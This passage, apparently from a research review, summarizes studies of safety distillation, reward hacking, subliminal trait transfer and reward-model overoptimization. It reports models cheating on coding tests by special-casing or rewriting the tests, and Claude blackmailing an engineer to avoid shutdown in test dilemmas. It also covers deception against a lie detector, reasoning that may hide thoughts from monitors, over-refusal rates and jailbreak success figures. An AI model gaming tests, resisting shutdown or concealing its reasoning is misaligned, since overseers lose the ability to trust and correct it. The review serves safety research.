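Distillation can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three small models to copy its replies. They then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts, including some in Swahili and Javanese, two languages absent from the training data. o1-mini seemed a suitable teacher because the jailbreaks succeeded against it only 3.1% of the time.

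| Jailbreak success | Before training | Trained on all of o1-mini's replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three got worse after training on the full set. Llama's increase was within the variation between repeated runs, but Gemma's 16.6-point increase exceeded it. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters also got worse.

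Unlike deliberative alignment, this training showed the students o1-mini's replies without the reasoning behind them, and nobody filtered the replies. About a third were what the paper calls "boundary" refusals, which engage with a sensitive topic but stay safe. A student that sees only such a reply may learn to engage with the topic without learning where to stop. Removing everything except simple refusals reversed the damage for two models and reduced it for Gemma (last column), which supports this explanation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also suggest that the students amplified o1-mini's weaknesses and forgot some of their earlier safety training, but they did not test either explanation separately.

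In at least one case, a model seemed safer before training partly because it often failed to give a useful answer. At that stage, 87% of Qwen's replies in Swahili were irrelevant or made no sense. Training made them more coherent, and the share of unsafe replies rose roughly as the share of useless ones fell.

The models' accuracy on GSM8K maths problems also fell by 5 to 8 points, and the cleaner data recovered little or none of that. Researchers call this loss of reasoning ability from safety training the *safety tax*. Training on reasoning can also make a model less safe. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), training on reasoning from DeepSeek R1 made two models more resistant to one kind of attack, barely changed two others, and raised the attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B from 7.9% to 58.6%.

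### Using the model as its own teacher

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, use a form of deliberative alignment with a single rule and the model as its own teacher. They assume that a model which complies with a harmful request can often still recognize the request as harmful. They add an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and a refusal, Llama Guard removes the failures, and the researchers delete the instruction before fine-tuning the model on what remains. For harmless prompts, they use the model's ordinary answers.

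Their argument for using the model's own text starts from an identity. Let α be the share of the original model's answers to a prompt that pass the safety filter, and let r be any distribution over passing answers. Then:

KL(r ‖ original model) = −log α + KL(r ‖ original model's passing answers)

If the model refuses the wifi request in 20% of its drafts, the first term is −log 0.2, or about 1.6 nats, and it applies to every safe target. The second term is zero only if r consists of the model's own passing answers in their original proportions. A teacher that writes safe answers in a different style adds to the second term. The instruction to refuse also adds to it, and Lee and colleagues prove a bound on that increase. They acknowledge that a small divergence does not guarantee good performance.

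Their experiments with outside teachers show why the second term might matter. SafeChain, a method that trains on reasoning from a 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's rate of harmful answers on StrongReject from 8% to 41%. ThinkSafe lowered it to 0.3% and raised average reasoning accuracy from 74.5% to 77.2%. Matching the teacher's size to the student's did not solve the problem, as a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on refusals from a similarly sized DeepSeek model. An outside teacher sometimes did better on safety, though. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a method called STAR-1 produced a safer student than ThinkSafe but lost three points in reasoning.

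Filtering without the instruction did not reduce failures. Lee and colleagues sampled five ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. If a model answers a prompt safely 95% of the time, this filter keeps the prompt with probability 0.95^5, or 77%. If the model answers safely 20% of the time, the probability is 0.03%. The training set therefore consists almost entirely of prompts the model already answers safely. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the average failure rate, which counts harmful answers and needless refusals, rose from 19.6% to 21.3% with this filtering. ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5%.

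### Correcting the model token by token

ThinkSafe trains on a fixed set of answers. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that this is a second source of the safety tax. Their method, OPSA, has the student learn on its own text, as in Search-E1. A frozen copy of the original model, with an instruction added to its prompt, corrects the student at each token:

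loss = average over the student's answers y of Σ_t KL( teacher(· | instruction, prompt, y up to t) ‖ student(· | prompt, y up to t) )

The teacher's instruction is to refuse harmful prompts and help with harmless ones. In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues use an equal mixture of this KL divergence and its reverse.

Suppose the student answers the wifi request with "Sure, here are the steps". The student gave "Sure" a high probability as the first word, but the teacher, which has the instruction in its prompt, gives it a very low one, so the loss at that position is large. Forty words later, both models are continuing a half-written list of steps and their predictions mostly match, which leaves little to correct. On 500 harmful requests, Fu and colleagues found that the divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens, had faded after about 30, and was concentrated on particular words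 such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly". Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of a stored answer equal weight, so the few that determine whether the model complies make up a small part of the training.

The method only works if the instruction changes what the teacher does. Fu and colleagues measure this with the *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful prompts that the original model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. They generated 30 instructions and compared three in full. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a mild one-sentence instruction flipped 11% of prompts, and the student trained with it still gave harmful answers to 73% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The strictest instruction flipped 78%, and its student gave harmful answers to 5%. The three instructions ranked in the same order on the other two models.

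The paper reports that over-refusal did not rise along with the flip rate, but its detailed results contradict this. The smallest model's refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.3% with the mildest instruction to about 24% with the strictest, with large differences between training sets. The strictest instruction also forbids the teacher to offer a safer alternative. A student of this teacher learns to decline the wifi request and is discouraged from suggesting a lawful way to get online, and the benchmarks do not penalise it for omitting that suggestion.

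Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with their own version of ThinkSafe on five models, using the same prompts. Each cell in the table lists percentages in the order given by its heading.

| Model | Harmful answers: original / ThinkSafe / OPSA | Harmless requests refused: ThinkSafe / OPSA | Reasoning score: original / ThinkSafe / OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
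| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

OPSA and ThinkSafe both removed most of the harmful answers from every model except the small DeepSeek one. OPSA lowered reasoning scores by 0.4 points on average, compared with 3.5 for ThinkSafe. It also refused fewer harmless requests than ThinkSafe on four of the five models, though still more than the original models, which refused under 2%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy training, because OPSA instructs its teacher to be helpful on harmless prompts and ThinkSafe has no equivalent instruction. That difference could explain some of the gap in over-refusal.

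Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the smallest Qwen3 and found much less benefit from the on-policy approach. Their version of on-policy self-distillation had an average failure rate of 28.9%, against 29.7% for ThinkSafe, and took 37 hours instead of 3. A ThinkSafe variant that also kept the model close to its original predictions on harmless prompts reached 26.4% in about three and a half hours. The two teams used different instructions and trained different parts of the network. Lee and colleagues used a fairly mild instruction, and if the flip rate matters as much as Fu and colleagues found, a weak teacher may explain why Lee and colleagues' on-policy student gained so little.

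### Attackers who adapt

Fu and colleagues also attacked the trained models in four ways. The table shows average success rates for the attacks on which OPSA did best and worst relative to ThinkSafe.

| Model | Attacker supplies the start of the reply: ThinkSafe / OPSA | Attacker adapts to the replies: ThinkSafe / OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5.7% / 2.3% | 25.8% / 33.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.8% / 0.0% | 22.0% / 17.2% |
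| Qwen3 8B | 0.2% / 0.0% | 8.6% / 12.8% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 14.3% / 3.6% | 34.8% / 25.8% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 8.2% / 0.4% | 18.0% / 20.5% |

The first attack directly exploits shallow alignment. OPSA probably resists it so well because the student sometimes begins a harmful answer during training, and the teacher corrects it from that point on. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request does not depend on the answer's opening words, and OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe against it on three of the five models.

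Average success rates can also understate how exposed a model is. Jailbreak templates written by people succeeded in 0.7% of attempts against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 after OPSA, but at least one template worked for 61.6% of the harmful behaviours in the test. ThinkSafe's figures were 1.4% and 90.6%. The share of behaviours with at least one success is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker needs only one template to work.

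### How much the written reasoning decides

OPSA's corrections are concentrated in the first few tokens, which raises a doubt about deliberative alignment. If a reasoning model has already settled on an answer when it starts to think, its reasoning adds little protection. For four open reasoning models, Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the internal activations at the first token of the reasoning whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one request that the model refused and one that it complied with, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, although the first word itself was almost no help in predicting refusal.

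A predictable outcome does not prove that the reasoning has no effect, since many requests are easy and careful thought would confirm the first impression. Their other experiments are stronger evidence that it has little effect. When they cut the reasoning off after a fifth of its length and had the model answer several times from that point, the answers nearly always agreed. They also switched the reasoning off entirely. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same usual outcome, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. When the reasoning appeared to switch to a different conclusion partway through, the switch usually had no measurable effect on the final answer.

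Ri and colleagues found that ThinkSafe and STAIR made these changes of mind rarer, including the few that affected the answer. So a distilled model may learn to write safety reasoning without relying on it much. The reasoning still seems to help during training. When Lee and colleagues removed it from ThinkSafe's refusals, the average failure rate of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, although the smallest Qwen3 improved slightly. They suggest that removing the reasoning hurts because switching between thinking on harmless prompts and not thinking on harmful ones disrupts the model's habits.

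Ri and colleagues also retested the trained models on prompts chosen to be difficult. ThinkSafe cut the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAIR's training reduced compliance to 53.8% and raised refusals of harmless requests to 45.3%. On XSTest, Lee and colleagues had measured an over-refusal rate of 1.2% for ThinkSafe on the same model. Fu and colleagues' version refused 1.3% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 14.9% of those from WildJailbreak, so the measured over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. If retention were measured only on harmful requests, this general shift towards refusing would be counted as a safety gain.

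## What filtered search results teach besides the answer

Most of the training methods described so far discard answers that fail a safety check and train on the rest. The check usually covers only the final answer, but fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the stored text, so the model can also learn behaviour that the check didn't cover. If a model plans the wifi hack in detail and then declines, the refusal passes the check and the planning becomes training data too.

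### Honest answers that taught cheating

Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this on data with no bad answers left in it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with test cases, one of which was always wrong. To pass a wrong test, a program has to cheat, for example by returning the expected wrong output for that one input. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it is meant to check. The experiment had four steps:

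1. The model wrote its reasoning and a solution under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem, used a language model to label the cheats, and selected honest solutions. They then filtered out any remaining cheats, which left 146 examples.
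3. They deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions and the reasoning that came with them.
4. They tested the result on new problems from the same collection.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original, and nearly as much as a model trained only on cheats with the system prompt left in. One reader called the second comparison misleading, because a model trained with the prompt in place can learn to cheat only when told to. The better control is a model trained on the same honest solutions with the prompt left in, and that model cheated less after training than before.

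The problem seems to have come from the reasoning in the training data. The model mentioned a test case in half of the examples, said it intended to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and its test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a special condition to get around it, and then wrote a correct program. The filter correctly accepted the program, but the model was also trained on the plan to get around the test.

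Fine-tuning also raises the score of each word in the example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word, so unlikely words get the largest push. Without the system prompt, GPT-4o-mini would probably have written much of the honest code anyway, so training on that code changed the model little. Talk of satisfying the tests was less likely, so training raised its score more.

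### Why the same examples can raise or lower cheating

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. With the prompt removed, GPT-4o cheated more after training, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before training, cheated less. Every model cheated more than it did when trained with the prompt left in.

A simple calculation can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that a draft whose reasoning dwells on the tests cheats 40% of the time, and any other draft cheats 10% of the time. Under the cheating prompt, 60% of drafts dwell on the tests, which gives an overall cheating rate of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 28%. After the filter removes every cheat, the share of the remaining drafts that dwell on the tests is

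0.6 × 0.6 / 0.72 = 50%

These figures are invented to match the 28% and 50% in the experiment. Suppose training copies this mix of reasoning and changes nothing else.

| Invented example | Dwells on the tests, before → after | Cheats, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt left in | 60% → 50% | 28% → 25% |
| Prompt removed, model seldom dwells on tests | 10% → 50% | 13% → 25% |
| Prompt removed, model often dwells on tests | 80% → 50% | 34% → 25% |

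Real training on honest answers should also weaken the link between such reasoning and cheating. The calculation leaves out this effect, which would lower all three final figures.

The same reasoning shows when an ordinary safety search is exposed to this problem. If a model trains on its own unfiltered answers to the same prompt, the average update is zero, because the answers already have the probabilities the model gives them. A filter changes how common a feature is by the ratio

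share of answers with the feature that pass / share of all answers that pass

Plain best-of-N with an unchanged prompt therefore makes a reasoning habit more common only if the habit tends to accompany approved answers. Planning the wifi hack should become rarer, since it often ends in a hacking guide. Stock phrases or a preachy tone may become more common if they accompany refusals. The risk is larger when a developer generates answers under one prompt and trains under another, because the filter then no longer limits how far the reasoning can shift. Deliberative alignment also changes the prompt, by deleting the safety rules, but those rules discourage misbehaviour, so the reasoning they produce should mostly help.

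### Objections to the experiment

Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and with just 146 examples, a few unusual ones could affect the result. The sample was small enough for them to check much of the data by hand. They searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three cheats that the labelling model had missed.

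One reader doubted that the filter had caught everything. The best evidence against this is the multiple-choice version, in which the model chose between an honest program and a cheating one. The effect still appeared, even though this version didn't rely on a judge to tell the programs apart.

Another reader suggested that the filter had selected the wrong problems. If it dropped those where cheating comes naturally, the remaining data would show a model talking about cheating mainly where cheating was impractical. The researchers answered that when they drew ten solutions per problem, they often got an honest one even where cheating came naturally, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

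The most important missing control is a model trained on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If its cheating did not rise, the reasoning would be responsible for the increase; otherwise, the programs themselves would have to carry some trace of the prompt. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable. They had partial evidence that the reasoning was responsible, since the data also affected models other than the one that wrote it. The test matters for the reasoning models that Ri and colleagues studied, because their written thoughts often had little influence on their answers, so bad reasoning might do less harm in them.

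A developer could also score the reasoning and keep only examples in which it looks clean. One of the researchers guessed that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Rewarding clean reasoning risks teaching a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which would make the model harder to monitor.

### The same actions with better reasons

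Anthropic has found a similar effect in the other direction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in invented dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the harmful action, and fine-tuned on them. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%.

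They then added instructions about values to the system prompt while generating the transcripts, applied the same kind of filter, and deleted the instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%. In these transcripts, the model more often explained its values when it acted well, whereas in the earlier set it often ignored the chance to misbehave. They had switched off the models' private reasoning, so the explanations were part of the visible reply. Datasets cut to the same size gave similar results, so the amount of data was not the cause.

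Training on such close copies of the test may improve the model's behavior only on that test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also trained on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and a better result on a broader assessment. Nearly all of the benefit came from a last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

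### Training under a more permissive prompt

If removing a bad prompt can teach bad habits, a developer might reverse the swap. In *recontextualization*, the model generates answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, then trains on them as if it had written them under a prompt that permits that misbehaviour. For the wifi request, the model might draft answers under an instruction to obey the law, then train on them under an instruction that permits anything. A good answer becomes an example of behaving well even when allowed not to. If the scorer approves a bad answer by mistake, the model learns to associate that answer with a permission that ordinary users won't have given.

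*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, from much the same team as the cheating experiment, includes tests of the kind of loop that safety distillation relies on. In one, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, a scorer chose the best by a measure that was easy to game, such as counting keywords, and the model trained on the winners. When the same prompt was used for generation and training, gaming increased, whichever prompt it was. Recontextualization, which uses a different prompt for training, reduced gaming to below its starting level. Training prompts that invited the model to overfit the scoring criteria in general worked better than ones that named the exact trick, so a developer may not need to know a scorer's flaws in detail.

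Another test used three rounds of expert iteration on Qwen3-8B-Base, with a reward for both quality and flattery. Recontextualization matched ordinary training on quality and produced less flattery. This is the most relevant result for repeated distillation, although three rounds is few and flattery is a mild fault.

The evidence on deception is weaker. The researchers trained a small Llama model against a lie detector that caught 70% of lies, and recontextualization at first appeared to prevent the model from learning to deceive. They later found that the method had caused the training algorithm to ignore many of the examples. Unrelated prompts that had this side effect worked about as well, so the permissive wording may have contributed little. Recontextualization can also do slightly worse than ordinary training when the detector is good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model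 deceived 11.2% of the time before training, 4.4% after ordinary training and 6.0% after recontextualization.

Training on filtered search results also tends to make models slightly worse at following instructions. In the lie detector test, every training prompt told the model to lie, but only a quarter of its answers were deceptive at the start. The model could learn from this that instructions don't matter much. It also becomes harder for testers to make the model misbehave deliberately, which is usually welcome but can interfere with testing.

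*Inoculation prompting* is a related method that changes only the training prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training. However, a user can bring the behaviour back by typing the training prompt. Africa and Holmes trained three open models on harmful advice with one of the better versions of the method, and typing the prompt drew misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in the cases where the test was informative. When they used an invented token that users cannot type, the rate was at most 8%. They conclude that the model still has the behaviour, but users can't enter the input that triggers it. Their version also failed on flattery and harassment.

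Protection during reinforcement learning is less consistent. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks without protection cheated up to about 50% of the time. When trained with inoculation prompting, it cheated 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the test prompt.

### A few cheats that pass the filter

In the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, every answer was honest. In practice, filters let some bad answers through, and *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a few of them can matter. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests the solution, so instead of writing a correct expression, it can cheat by rewriting the test to always pass. The researchers can check the arithmetic separately, so they always know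 whether the model solved the puzzle or cheated.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, including fewer than 200 cheats (about 1.2%). They fine-tuned smaller models on this set and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

After fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. The susceptible ones began exploiting the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 96% of its answers. When trained with reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning, it did not learn to cheat. Nearly all of its cheats copied the examples by disabling the test. A smaller Qwen model that had discovered cheating without any examples changed the puzzle's target number instead.

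The cheating spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. They mostly did so by hard-coding the visible tests' expected outputs, a trick the model had not learned from the puzzle.

One per cent of cheats in the training data is enough to teach some models to cheat, but not others. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all, and some smaller models' cheating rates stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues gave three small models sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three learned to cheat, though they started later with 5%.

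When the researchers removed every cheat before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any method they tried. This required a perfect check of the arithmetic, and no such check exists for whether an answer is safe. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a method that doesn't need one. It rewards the model for passing the test and also for giving answers that a second network cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Even with cheats in 10% of the demonstrations, cheating rose briefly early in training and then fell to near zero. The paper's explanation is that once cheating became common, the second network could recognize it as the model's own work. This method relies on most of the demonstrations being good.

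A model trained on its own search results faces the danger shown in Countdown-Code only if the scorer approves some bad answers and a later round optimizes against the same scorer. A repeated safety loop can easily meet both conditions, because it often keeps one scorer throughout. A safety test after the first round might not detect the problem, just as the fine-tuned models looked honest until reinforcement learning began.

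### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even a filter that reads the reasoning may not be enough. In *subliminal learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a student model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

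The effect has appeared reliably only when teacher and student start from the same base model. A model trained on its own search results always meets this condition. The teacher must also differ from the student in some way, and a special prompt or an earlier round of training can create that difference.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up close to safety distillation. The researchers told each model to prefer an animal and had it write out reasoning for maths problems. They removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal, then trained the same base model on the remaining reasoning, without the instruction to prefer the animal. The probability of naming the animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five models, but by 13.3 points for Gemma 3 4B and by less than one point for Llama 3 8B.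 A penalty for moving away from the base model, strongest early in training, cut the average rise to 0.85 points and kept most of the improvement in maths.

Students can inherit weakened safety in the same way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a teacher's tendency to refuse by altering its internal activations, then trained students on its answers to harmless requests only. They measured the retention ratio for this harm, meaning the share of the teacher's safety loss that each student inherited. The ratio reached 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. The most heavily altered teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. Llama 2 7B inherited almost nothing until its teacher was badly compromised, and then inherited up to 32%.

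On-policy training does not prevent the transfer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher only supplied probabilities for the words they chose. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, more than when the student copied the teacher's text. On maths problems it rose only to 24.5%. In a run with another model, removing every visibly misaligned answer before each update made no difference. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students back close to normal. In a method like OPSA, the teacher's flaws can therefore reach the student even if every training example looks harmless.

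Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It depended on *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers with its training system prompt, but in no more than about 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. A 2026 LessWrong post, cited in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), argues that the effect occurs at every size of addition, given enough data and the right learning rate.

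Konig and colleagues and Askin and colleagues both trained their students with LoRA, so their figures may overstate the risk for a developer who trains all the weights. The risk is small in a single round of plain best-of-N, where the teacher is the student itself under the same prompt. It is greater in a method such as STAR-S, which retrains the original model on the latest model's answers, because a fault that the latest model has picked up could pass to the original through answers that look harmless. Konig and colleagues measured only one round of distillation, so their results don't show whether the effect builds up over several.

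## The scorer's blind spots and models that judge themselves

The argument's second premise, that the scorer ranks answers correctly, is never exactly true. Occasional accidental errors do limited damage, but errors that recur and rank bad answers highly do much more, because the search selects for them.

### Noise and blind spots

Suppose again that a model gives an unsafe answer to the wifi request in 20% of its drafts. A pass/fail scorer mislabels 5% of drafts at random, and the search returns any draft that passes. The chance that this draft is unsafe is

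0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 1.3%

and it is practically the same with 8 drafts as with 64. Random errors like these are noise. They limit what the search can achieve, but drawing more drafts doesn't make them worse. Averaging also helps. If the scorer rates each draft three times and the majority decides, the failure rate drops to about 0.2%.

A *blind spot* is a kind of unsafe answer that the scorer rates as good. For example, the scorer might rate anything presented as fiction as good, and give a very high score to a hacking guide written as film dialogue because it is vivid and complete. Scoring that guide three times produces the same error each time.

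Suppose 1% of drafts are unsafe but fall into the scorer's blind spot and outscore everything else. Best-of-N then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of the N drafts is of this kind. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 7.7% for 8 drafts and 47% for 64. Wachi and colleagues' case of 100 and 500 drafts follows the same formula.

Most models also give unsafe answers that the scorer does catch, and search removes those. Suppose that of the 20% of drafts that are unsafe, 19 points are ordinary hacking guides, which the scorer ranks last, and one point is film dialogue, which it ranks first. The search then fails if any draft is film dialogue or if every draft is an ordinary guide:

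| Invented example: drafts per request | Unsafe answers the scorer detects | All unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 20% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 8 | almost none | 7.7% |
| 23 | almost none | 20.6% |
| 64 | almost none | 47.4% |

Three drafts work best here, and searching over 23 or more is worse than not searching. A developer who looks only at the scorer's ratings would see steady improvement even as the actual results got worse.

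Suppose the developer distils best-of-8 perfectly. The trained model gives unsafe answers 7.7% of the time instead of 20%, and retention is 100%. But film dialogue has risen from 1% of its answers to 7.7%. The scorer missed one unsafe answer in twenty before training and misses practically all of them afterwards, so it can't help remove the unsafe answers that remain.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the blind spot outscores everything. If the scorer merely rated film dialogue as highly as a good refusal, the search would choose between them at random and return dialogue about 1.2% of the time, however many drafts it drew. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. Best-of-N changes the rate of any bad behaviour by

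N × covariance(g, u^(N−1))

where g is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other, and u is the answer's quantile among the model's own drafts. The behaviour becomes more common if u^(N−1) is higher on average for bad answers than for the rest.

The amount of search therefore matters as well as the scorer. By the best-of-N formula, a bad answer scored at the 90th percentile is 3.8 times as likely to be chosen with 8 drafts as with one, but about 12 times less likely with 64, because another draft almost always scores higher. Only errors scored near the very top keep becoming more likely as drafts are added.

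### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Overoptimization* is when true quality rises and then falls while the measured score keeps climbing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made it measurable by using a large "gold" reward model in place of expensive human judgements. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized a policy against the smaller models, and tracked the scores from both.

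For best-of-N, they found that the gold score follows a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

gain in gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here α describes how well the small scorer works at first, and β describes how quickly its errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger scorers did better on both.

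If the peak falls at d = 2, or 4 nats, a search reaches it with about 150 drafts. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or some 24 million drafts, which nobody would pay for on a single request. But about 25 rounds of best-of-2, each distilled perfectly, would also cover 16 nats, so a distillation loop can go much further than any search a developer would run.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in DPO and related methods.

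The obvious remedy is to use several scorers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. They ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 drafts, and repeated the experiment with a quarter of the training labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human raters.

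With the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, best-of-N showed no overoptimization, even with the flipped labels. Averaging overoptimized with flipped labels, since one scorer's large overestimate can still raise the mean. The final gold scores were about 30% better than with a single scorer when the labels were clean, and about 75% better when some were flipped. Reinforcement learning needed a small KL penalty in addition. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as large to have the same effect, and it reduced performance considerably.

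These are strong results against noise, but the experiment was unlikely to reveal a blind spot that the scorers share with the gold model, because the five scorers learned from that model and it then graded the results. If the gold model gave high scores to film dialogue, the small scorers would learn to do the same, and the experiment would count that as success.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of scorers reduced overoptimization, and worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Several kinds of reward hacking survived because every member made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal reason for this, which is that combining scorers cancels only the errors that are independent. Suppose each of five scorers has a 10% chance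 of overrating a piece of film dialogue, and the search uses the lowest score. If the errors are independent, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases. If the scorers inherited the error from the same base model, all five overrate it 10% of the time, as often as a single scorer would.

### What current reward models get wrong

Reward models have improved a great deal since those experiments, but their known biases remain. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark.

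The first experiment tested the effect of length. For each of a set of grade-school maths problems, a model wrote a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly 480 words. A sound scorer should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. An older scorer favoured padding, a long-standing complaint. Several newer scorers, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, had the opposite fault and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

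The results for uncertainty were more uniform, with every scorer preferring a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer prefixed with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the prefix to the correct answer reduced accuracy at identifying it by an average of 22.6%. A search guided by such a scorer would tend to discard answers that admit uncertainty, which matters for safety wherever a confident mistake can hurt someone.

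Fein and colleagues could partly repair some of these biases. They averaged the scorer's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as a direction p, and removed that direction from every activation h:

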